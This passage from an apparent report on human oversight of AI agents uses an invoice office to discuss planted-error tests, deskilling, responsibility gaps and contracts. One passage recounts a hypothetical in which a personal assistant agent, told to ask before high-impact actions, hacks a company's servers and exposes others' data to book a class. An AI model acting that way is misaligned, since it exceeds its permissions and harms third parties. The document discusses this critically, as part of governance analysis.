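Another 40 trials would be just enough to rule out 80%. Halving the width of the original interval would take about 120 more trials, and the office would probably be using a different agent by the end of an 80-week test.

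The overall rate can also hide a weakness in catching one type of error. Suppose the 40 errors consisted of ten wrong suppliers, ten wrong amounts, ten duplicates and ten payments for goods that never arrived, and the clerk caught nine, nine, eight and two of them respectively. The interval for undelivered goods is 6% to 51%, and even the upper end is poor. If half of the agent's real errors were of this type, the clerk would catch only about 53% of all errors.

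### What airports have learned from planted threats

Many airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

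Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people catch real ones, at least in baggage screening.

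About 100 planted images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the individual. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per person, and reaching 0.9 about 390. The office's 40 trials are therefore a poor basis for disciplining a clerk.

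Planted errors must also look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for such flaws instead of threats. Similarly, if all the false payments have round invoice numbers, the clerk may learn to spot the numbers.

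People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur. Planting errors makes them less rare, so the clerk may do better during the test than before it. This is a reason to keep planting a few errors permanently, even after the manager has a good estimate of how often the clerk misses them.

### Approval rates and other indirect signals

Offices can look for some signs of weak oversight without planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. A falling rate of overrides, meaning decisions to reject or change the agent's work, could show that a reviewer is giving in to the agent. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

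Each signal can have an innocent explanation. A clerk may get faster through experience, or ask fewer questions because the display has improved. The approval rate is especially hard to interpret. If an agent gets 2% of payments wrong and the clerk catches half of those errors, the clerk approves 99% of the payments. A clerk who catches every error made by an agent that is wrong 1% of the time also approves 99%. These signals are therefore more useful for deciding when to run a planted-error test than for judging a reviewer.

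Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that an employer may later use the data to evaluate staff. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people are rewarded for meeting it. A clerk rewarded for long reviews can leave a payment open without checking it, and one who earns a bonus for rejections can reject correct payments. The manager can reduce these risks by telling staff about the tests, reporting results for the team as a whole, and keeping individual results out of pay decisions.

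### Does overseeing AI erode the skills it needs?

People who do well on a test of oversight may get worse at it over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argued that operators lose skills and awareness of the situation as an automated system does more, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

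They extend this to AI agents. People who delegate work get less practice in finding evidence and questioning what they read, and beginners may never acquire those skills. Because the agent seldom needs help, its user also loses track of what it is doing. But the errors that most need a person to catch them tend to be unusual, and recognising them takes skill and familiarity. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train later systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the systems could learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

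The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to detect growths in some examinations in late 2021. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

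The comparison was not randomised, and the centres carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload could explain the result. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without AI in the first period, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A cause that affected every examination, such as workload, would fit this pattern as well as skill loss does.

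A later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after, but the adjusted difference between before and after was close to zero. Some of these less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

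Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unassisted work got worse. Both studies measured how well doctors work without AI, not how well they catch its mistakes, so the claim that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it is plausible but untested.

One reply is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that users of a search engine judge the results it returns, whereas users of an agent have to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their answer shows that adapting may be harder than before, but not that people will fail to adapt.

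Another reply is that tools will improve. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a better display cannot relieve fatigue from a long session or supply expertise that a reviewer lacks. The experiments with displays support both sides, since one display helped reviewers and another gave them false confidence. The office can check whether its clerk is adapting by repeating the planted-error test every few months with errors of similar difficulty.

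### Rotation, unassisted practice and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several ways to protect reviewers' abilities but did not test them. Rotation, in which people switch tasks before they tire, has indirect support from research on airport screeners. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites one study in which screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. This decline is a reason to try rotation, but it does not show that rotation helps people who review an AI's work.

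There is less evidence that unassisted practice helps. The clerk could match 20 invoices by hand each month before seeing the agent's results, but occasional practice may not be enough. The Polish doctors examined some patients without AI throughout, and their detection rate still fell. If the office had enough clerks, the manager could test the idea by having half of them practise and comparing the share of errors each group catches.

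Separating roles means that whoever reviews the agent's work does not benefit from approving it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview while also checking the hiring software for unfairness. These duties can conflict, which is a sound reason to separate them, but neither paper reports a trial of whether separation increases the share of errors that reviewers catch.

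### Finding out why a review fails

Sterz and colleagues also offer a way to diagnose a failed test. They argue that a person's oversight is effective only if it meets four conditions, each of which is a matter of degree.

| Condition | What the clerk needs | Possible failure | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the outcome | The bank run ignores the clerk's objection | Redesign the payment process |
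| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do | The delivery record is in another system, or the clerk can't interpret it | Show the record, or train the clerk |
| Self-control | The ability to pay attention, decide and act | Attention drifts during hours of similar payments | Shorten sessions or reduce the number of items |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | The clerk earns a bonus for clearing the queue | Change the bonus or the reviewer |

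The conditions come from philosophical analysis and include no threshold for how much of each is enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't rule out bad intentions, but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating.

Training is the right response when one reviewer misses errors that colleagues catch with the same information and time. It should include practice with the system's actual mistakes, because this can help people recognise them later, according to Sterz and colleagues. A general course may do little, as the trial with AI-trained physicians showed. At many European airports, screeners who score too low on planted images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

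If most reviewers miss the same type of error, the office should redesign the review. For example, the clerk may have caught only two of the ten payments for undelivered goods because the delivery records were hard to find. The manager could then display each record beside its payment and plant 20 more errors of that type. If the clerk now stops 16, the interval for the clerk's catch rate is 58% to 92%. This is above the earlier interval, so the new display has probably helped.

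### When to withdraw the system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, explains why an office should not simply keep a review that fails to catch errors. He examined 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded from earlier research that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that such policies can make matters worse, because a reviewer who cannot catch errors makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and gives vendors and agencies someone more junior to blame.

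Green would require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. He would not allow an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer.

Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic. They describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors. The Swedish screening trial also shows that a carefully designed division of work between people and AI can perform well. Despite these successes, each review process still needs its own supporting evidence, and Green's proposal would allow oversight that has it.

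A private office can apply the same burden of proof to its invoice software without holding a public vote. Before the test, the manager asks whether the office would let the agent make these payments with no review. If so, a failed test may only mean that the office should drop the review or replace it with an automated check. If not, a failed test means that the agent should stop making that type of payment until a new test shows that the review works. If the clerk still catches only five of the 20 payments for undelivered goods after the redesign, the manager can withdraw the agent's permission to pay for deliveries and let it keep paying the rent and the electricity bill.

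## When a person can fairly be held responsible

A test with planted errors can show that a clerk misses most payments for undelivered goods, but not whether the clerk is to blame, because the fault may lie with whoever designed the review.

Philosophers usually say that blame depends on control and knowledge. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. People can meet both conditions to varying degrees. Ignorance is a poor excuse when it is the person's own fault, as when a driver runs out of fuel after ignoring the gauge all day.

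### Control and knowledge in the invoice office

The clerk who uses the account-code assistant normally meets both conditions. The clerk can see the invoice next to the suggested code and can type a different code. Automation bias makes a wrong code harder to notice but not impossible, so it is at most a partial excuse.

The manager has full control over whether the weekly report goes out, but what they know depends on how they spend the hour on Friday. If they never open the e-mail in which Norfield Print agreed to wait until the 20th, they are responsible for not knowing the date. The missing $30,000 dispute is a harder case because nothing in the draft points to it. A manager who has worked with drafts like this for months knows that they leave things out, and has little excuse for not comparing this one with the list of open disputes. A manager in their first week has a better excuse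 if nobody has warned them about the omissions.

The payments clerk with nine seconds for each payment falls well short on both. The clerk can pull any single payment but can't examine them all, and knows that a few of the 200 are probably wrong but not which. The clerk can still choose which 30 to check properly. A clerk who spent the half hour on the rent and the electricity bill and ignored new suppliers would deserve some criticism, though much less than the manager who allowed only half an hour.

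### The responsibility gap

In these cases somebody in the office has enough control and knowledge to be at fault. Matthias argues that there may be no such person when a machine learns. He gives the example of a lift whose software learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory.

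1. People are responsible only for what they have enough control over, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The programmer of a learning machine does not write its behaviour line by line, and often cannot inspect what it has learned.
3. The machine goes on learning in use, so its surroundings shape its behaviour, and it must make some mistakes in order to learn.
4. In more and more situations nobody can supervise the machine, because it has better information than its operator, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
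5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
6. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so the gap will persist.

Matthias worries that harm for which nobody is to blame, which is not new, will become more common. For example, if a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

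The argument only partly fits current agents. Unlike the lift, which learns from every journey, a payment agent built on a language model doesn't necessarily learn from every invoice. But nobody wrote its behaviour line by line either, and its provider can't simply look up how it will treat the next invoice.

The claim about supervision also covers both cases where a person can't do the machine's job fast enough and cases where a supervisor costs too much. Nobody could direct 16 lifts in a 90-storey building as quickly as software does. In the second case, somebody decided not to pay for a supervisor and can be held responsible for that decision. Matthias considers having a human expert verify each result and take responsibility for it, but objects that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. He overlooks partial supervision. A clerk who examines 30 of the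 day's 200 payments can be held responsible for those 30, and the agent still saves the office most of the work.

### Replies to Matthias

One reply is that someone always chooses to use the machine. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses Roorda's version of this argument, which concerns autonomous weapons. Roorda argues that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, the blame traces back to that decision, even if no human was involved in the attack itself.

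This works well when the person who deployed the system knew enough to decide differently. The finance manager who switched off the name check despite a clerk's warning can't blame the agent for confusing Norfield Print with Norfield Paints. It works less well when that person could not judge the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that giving commanders an official procedure does not make them able to follow it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess, from the weapon's accuracy to the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software. A finance manager who can't see how the agent matches suppliers, and whose vendor won't explain it, has a similar difficulty on a smaller scale.

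Another reply is that the number of errors can be predicted even if the individual errors can't. The office doesn't know which payments will go wrong next week, but if it makes 1,000 payments with an error rate of 2%, it should expect about 20 errors. Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for one. But a person can normally be blamed for harm without having foreseen the particular victim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink beforehand. Similarly, a manager who runs an agent with a known error rate and no precautions is to blame for taking that risk, whichever supplier loses its money.

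The disagreement is partly about what the person is responsible for. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling lifts without a proper warning of their dangers, but treats this as a separate matter from responsibility for the lift's behaviour. In practice, an injured party may care little about the distinction. Foreseeing a risk is not enough for blame, however, if taking it was reasonable. If clerks working by hand got 3% of payments wrong, an office that switched to an agent with a 2% error rate and sensible checks has done nothing wrong, although it knew that errors would happen. Nor does the reply cover a kind of failure that nobody had reason to expect. (Courts have their own tests of what a person should have foreseen.)

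People can also accept responsibility in advance. Matthias himself says that operators accept it when they run an ordinary machine as its manufacturer specifies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, add the case of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person can't blame the coin, because they know the result will be random. If the manager signs a statement accepting responsibility for the agent's payments, Norfield Print at least has someone who must explain the error and put it right.

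Accepting responsibility for an error does not make a person at fault. A manager who did everything reasonable and then apologises for a freak error has behaved well. Acceptance also means little if the person does not understand what they are accepting. A clerk who signs for an AI agent because the boss insists may have no idea what the agent does.

These replies leave a gap, but a smaller one than Matthias describes. It contains only cases where the provider, the office and the clerk all took reasonable care and the agent still failed in a way none of them had reason to expect. As Matthias notes, societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are no one's fault.

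### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent the gap by setting out conditions that designers can work towards. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics wanted to rule out arrangements in which a person merely presses a button when a light comes on. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

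Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the facts had been different in a way that mattered to those people, the system would have acted differently. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed to do this. Its answers were good, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

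Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold that same person accountable for its effects.

To apply tracking to the payment agent, the office has to state the relevant reason for paying a firm, which is that the firm supplied the goods and they have arrived. An agent that pays Norfield Paints for Norfield Print's work is responding to a similar name, much as the other software responded to snow. The manager can test whether the agent tracks the right reason by taking an invoice it handles correctly and changing one fact at a time, such as the supplier number or the delivery record. If the agent still pays when the goods have not arrived, it isn't tracking that reason, however accurate it is overall.

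The manager can also make the agent's task easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that separate lanes could keep a self-driving car under control even if it can't deal safely with cyclists. The office could refuse any invoice without a supplier number, so the agent never has to rely on names.

Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. Suppose the provider's engineers know that the agent accepts approximate names, but assume that customers will check the matches. The manager knows that the office must answer for its payments, but believes that "supplier matched" means the agent compared account numbers. Nobody both understands the system and feels responsible for how the office uses it, so nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same combination among programmers and military commanders, and regard it as a responsibility gap. The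 gap would close if someone showed the manager how the agent handles similar names and then stated clearly that the manager answers for the setting.

Users have a duty too. Van den Hoven holds that pilots should check before a flight, or have someone check for them, whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make such checks possible. A payments clerk who discovers on the first day that the invoices are in another system should therefore report it. If the clerk says nothing for a year and then misses an error, the clerk is partly responsible for it because of that silence. If the clerk reports the problem and the manager does nothing, that responsibility moves to the manager.

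The account leaves users to make some of the hardest decisions, such as how reliably a system must respond to reasons, and whose reasons count when the manager wants speed and the supplier wants accuracy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it. They also stress that control does not make an action right. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control and therefore to blame.

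### The moral crumple zone

Even when designers or managers are responsible for an error, the public may blame whoever was nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator, who had only limited control, absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology rather than a person.

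One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, letting cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

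Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had built a control room that misled them, and the managers had known for weeks about the problem behind the clogged pipe and chose not to shut down the reactor. A presidential commission identified systemic problems, yet wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". As Elish observes, "human error" generally refers to the operator, so the term tends to leave out mistakes by managers and designers.

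Formal rules can have the same effect. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though the autopilot flies it most of the time. Elish therefore argues that the pilot now shares control with the software but is still the one held responsible.

Operators are not always blamed when a system fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction unless patients complained of pain, and the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation. Elish suggests that operators are most exposed to blame just after a highly publicised accident. She chose her cases to explain a pattern in public perception, so they do not show how common that pattern is or how courts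 would decide.

### When blaming the reviewer is fair

A reviewer can be at fault, even though there is a danger of treating reviewers as a crumple zone. Suppose the clerk has 15 minutes for each large payment, as in the new arrangement, but approves six in a minute to leave early, and one of them is for goods that never arrived. It is fair to blame the clerk, who had the time, information and power to stop the payment but did not check it.

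It is unfair to blame a clerk who had only nine seconds to check, or who looked carefully at a convincing forgery. To judge whether blame is fair, the office should ask whether a conscientious colleague in the same position would have caught the error. Planted-error tests provide some evidence. If most clerks fail to notice that goods were not delivered, one clerk's failure to notice is better evidence of a problem with the display than of carelessness. In Anthropic's experiment, about six in seven testers approved the dangerous command, so it would be odd to single out one of them as careless.

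Comparisons with colleagues have limits. A whole team may skip its checks because nobody has ever complained, in which case each member falls short while doing what is normal for the team. A clerk who catches nine errors out of ten will also sometimes miss one after checking properly. The activity log is better evidence in a single case because it can show whether the clerk opened the delivery record.

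Blaming the clerk may be fair but not enough. If the clerk was careless and the manager had ignored two requests for a better display, both are at fault. Disciplining only the clerk leaves the next clerk with the same display. Green warns that human oversight gives agencies and vendors someone more junior to blame. That could happen here, because the manager who investigates the error may be the person who designed the review.

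### What mock jurors and physicians think

Experiments suggest that people's judgements of blame depend on what the AI advised as well as on what the person did. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about radiologists who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what they told the jurors about an AI system.

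| What the jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often scans it clears are abnormal | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed every time. The gap between the first two groups could be due to chance, but the rise to nearly 75% is too large for that. Some extra blame may be fair because the AI's warning gave the radiologist a reason to look again, but how much depends on how reliable such warnings are. If 80 of every 100 scans that an AI flags turn out to be healthy, a radiologist who overrules it will usually be right. Bernstein says that jurors who learned about the AI's error rates were more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it.

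A follow-up with 282 mock jurors tested whether the radiologist's procedure affected how jurors judged the error. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that in both versions of the case, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly found nothing. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The extra reading was evidence of care even though it didn't help the patient. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality, and that the study cannot predict real verdicts.

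Following an AI's advice can also protect a physician whose treatment does harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and Germany to judge a physician whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a cancer patient. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. The US part repeated a study of 2,000 adults from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021).

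Americans rated physicians' reasonableness on a seven-point scale, giving 5.45 to those who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 to those who rejected it. German physicians, whom the researchers included because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, physicians received about the same rating whether they accepted or rejected its advice.

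The most telling comparison is between two physicians who both gave the unusual dose, one following the AI and the other overruling it. Americans rated the first physician as more reasonable (5.16 versus 4.74), as did German physicians, but German laypeople's ratings did not differ significantly. The data date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers excluded almost half of the American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing.

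Hindsight probably affects such judgements as well. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. The names Norfield Print and Norfield Paints are also easy to tell apart once someone has put them side by side.

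In all of these experiments a physician made the final decision, so the results do not show whether people blame the user less, or the provider more, when an agent acts alone. Elish describes one case in which more autonomy did not protect the human operator from blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in safety features were disabled while it drove itself.

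Who gets blamed also affects how people do their jobs. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because the disagreement will be used against them if they are wrong. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests, Baird says. A payments clerk who expects the same treatment will hold every payment the software flags, including correct ones, and suppliers will wait longer for their money.

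## Assigning duties within an organisation and by contract

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. In 2026, researchers at the Wharton School, a US business school, surveyed more than 1,000 of them about serious AI errors. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter named the employee using the system, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About a tenth named the vendor, and roughly as many were unsure.

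Some of these answers are compatible, because one person can have the duty to check a payment while another deserves the blame for the error. But if the clerk and the risk team each think the other checks new suppliers, probably nobody does. Senior executives are often unclear too about who decides. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which 34% of top executives and 53% of board members said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI.

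### Power, information and time

A duty should go to someone who has the power, information and time to perform it well. Assigning it to anyone else creates a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of the cases in Entrepreneur's article shows that a single error can call for duties in more than one place. An employee of a large US retailer used AI to automate e-mails to customers, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee could have tried the instructions on ten messages first. But a limit on how many messages the system could send in an hour was probably a matter for whoever ran the e-mail system. (The story comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees and so has an interest in stories about their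 mistakes.)

Senior people can also have duties without power. *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control* (2026) describes an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, in which two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Of all respondents, 70% said the business was adopting technology faster than IT could track it. An office therefore needs a list of the AI systems its staff use before it can divide up the duties.

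The list of duties should name people, even where software does the work, because software cannot be held accountable. If an office makes "the agent" responsible for checking payments, nobody is accountable for those checks. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes a Boston University study of how managers assign accountability. Among managers whose organisations had made agents an established part of their work, calling the AI an employee reduced the share of accountability they assigned to the manager by about 9 percentage points and raised the AI system's share by about 8.

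### Who controls what

An office depends on companies it may never deal with directly. IMDA's paper lists what each participant can control, and the table condenses that list. The working group meant it as a starting point for discussion rather than a legal classification.

| Participant | Can control | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and limits on what the model will do | How customers adapt, instruct and use the model |
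| Tool provider | How the tool works, its security and who may connect to it | When an agent decides to use it |
| System provider | The agent's design, its choice of tools, and its approval and monitoring features | How far the customer relies on it, and the quality of the customer's data |
| Deployer | Permissions, extra safeguards, oversight procedures and rules for staff | Flaws in the system's design and failures of other companies' tools |
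| User | Instructions, approvals and reliance on the results | The same flaws and failures |
| Affected third party | Very little, beyond challenging a decision or seeking a remedy | Everyone else's choices |

In the invoice office, the company is the deployer, the payments clerk is a user and Norfield Print is an affected third party. If the company had built the agent, it would also be the system provider.

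The model developer can change how the model behaves for every customer, but does not know that this office buys from both Norfield Print and Norfield Paints. The office knows this but cannot change the model. The system provider can make the agent compare supplier numbers instead of names, but may not realise how often the names are similar. To prevent the wrong payment, each of them needed information or power that another had.

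IMDA's working group disagreed about how much to expect of developers. Some members thought developers should deal only with general risks, such as invented facts and data leaks, because they cannot anticipate every use. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model, so they should build in strong safeguards and tell customers more about what can go wrong. Telling customers more would help on either view, especially if the warnings are specific. If the finance manager knows that this agent accepts approximate supplier names, that is a good reason to keep the name check on, but a general warning that agents may behave unexpectedly gives the manager nothing to act on.

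A user's duties also need a limit. In a case the group invented, Alice tells her personal assistant agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent can't open the document with her details because the company hosting it is doing maintenance. It reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks the host's servers and exposes other people's data. Alice could prevent this only by watching the agent all the time, which the group recognised could be a large burden, yet the provider's terms make her responsible for whatever the agent does.

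Singapore also has a governance framework for agents, which recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and autonomy before using it, decide where a person must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and inform and train its users. Most of these tasks fall to the company deploying the agent, where someone has to do each of them.

### A responsibility table for the invoice office

The finance manager is the process owner, the person in charge of how the office handles invoices from start to finish. The table is based on the arrangement described earlier for the payment agent, in which the clerk approves the riskier payments and an automated check holds other doubtful ones.

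| Duty | Account-code assistant | Drafted report | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set permissions | Finance manager | Finance manager | Finance manager; a second person must agree before anyone switches off a check |
| Check output | Clerk, for every code | Finance manager, starting with the claims that matter most | Payments clerk, for about 30 of the day's 200 payments; finance manager answers for the automated check on the rest |
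| Monitor results over time | Finance manager, from a monthly sample | Finance manager, from a record of corrections | Finance manager, from a weekly sample and planted errors; provider, for faults that affect many customers |
| Stop the system | Clerk can overrule a suggestion; finance manager can switch it off | Finance manager | Payments clerk or a named deputy, by cutting off its access to the bank |
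| Answer to suppliers | Finance manager, for the company | Finance manager, for the company | Finance manager, for the company |
| Report faults | Clerk to finance manager | Finance manager to provider | Payments clerk to finance manager the same day; finance manager to provider; provider to its customers |

The clerk who uses the assistant sees all 1,000 account codes each week and can change any of them, while the payments clerk examines only about 150 payments. The other 850 depend on the rules the manager approved and the software the provider wrote. If one of those goes to the wrong firm, it makes little sense to ask why the payments clerk missed it. As the software does more by itself, people make more of the decisions before any invoice arrives, so more of the duties belong to those who choose the rules and build the system.

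The manager can test the table by asking each person how they would perform their duties tomorrow. Suppose the payments clerk notices that the agent is paying every invoice twice. If only the manager has the bank login that suspends the agent, and the manager is on a flight, the clerk cannot carry out their duty to stop it. The clerk needs the login and a written assurance that nobody will blame them for late fees if they stop the agent over a false alarm.

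The manager's own duties may fail the test for lack of time. Sampling 50 payments at three minutes each takes two and a half hours a week. Checking the report takes an hour, and preparing the planted errors might take another half hour. If the manager has only two hours for all of this, some of it will not get done, and the monitoring is most likely to be skipped because nobody is waiting for it. Then the sample has to shrink or somebody else has to take it over.

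Under the table's division of duties, the manager also monitors a system that the manager set up. A manager who had switched off the name check would be the one looking for the resulting errors. The office's outside accountant could instead read the record of changed settings once a month, which would take a few minutes and let someone with no stake in those decisions question them.

The manager can't assign the duties listed under the provider's name, because the provider is a separate company. Unless the contract requires the provider to report faults to its customers, the manager can only hope that it will.

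### How contracts move losses

A contract can set out a provider's duties and also determine who bears the loss when an agent goes wrong. Providers usually write the first draft. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that under many technology agreements the customer bears the risk of an agent's actions. Unless the customer negotiates hard, the provider typically supplies the software "as is", without promising that it is accurate, reliable or fit for its purpose.

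A liability cap limits how much the provider pays even when it is at fault. According to the trade publication Reworked, the major providers of AI to businesses typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees and exclude consequential losses, such as lost business. Suppose the office pays $500 a month for the software and a fault in the payment agent costs it $23,000. Under such a cap, the office could recover at most $6,000 and would bear the other $17,000. If the disclaimer means that the provider never promised correct payments, the office may recover nothing. A customer that pays little has even less protection. ConductAtlas, which keeps records of companies' terms, quotes a clause in which Meta limits its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer paid over the past twelve months.

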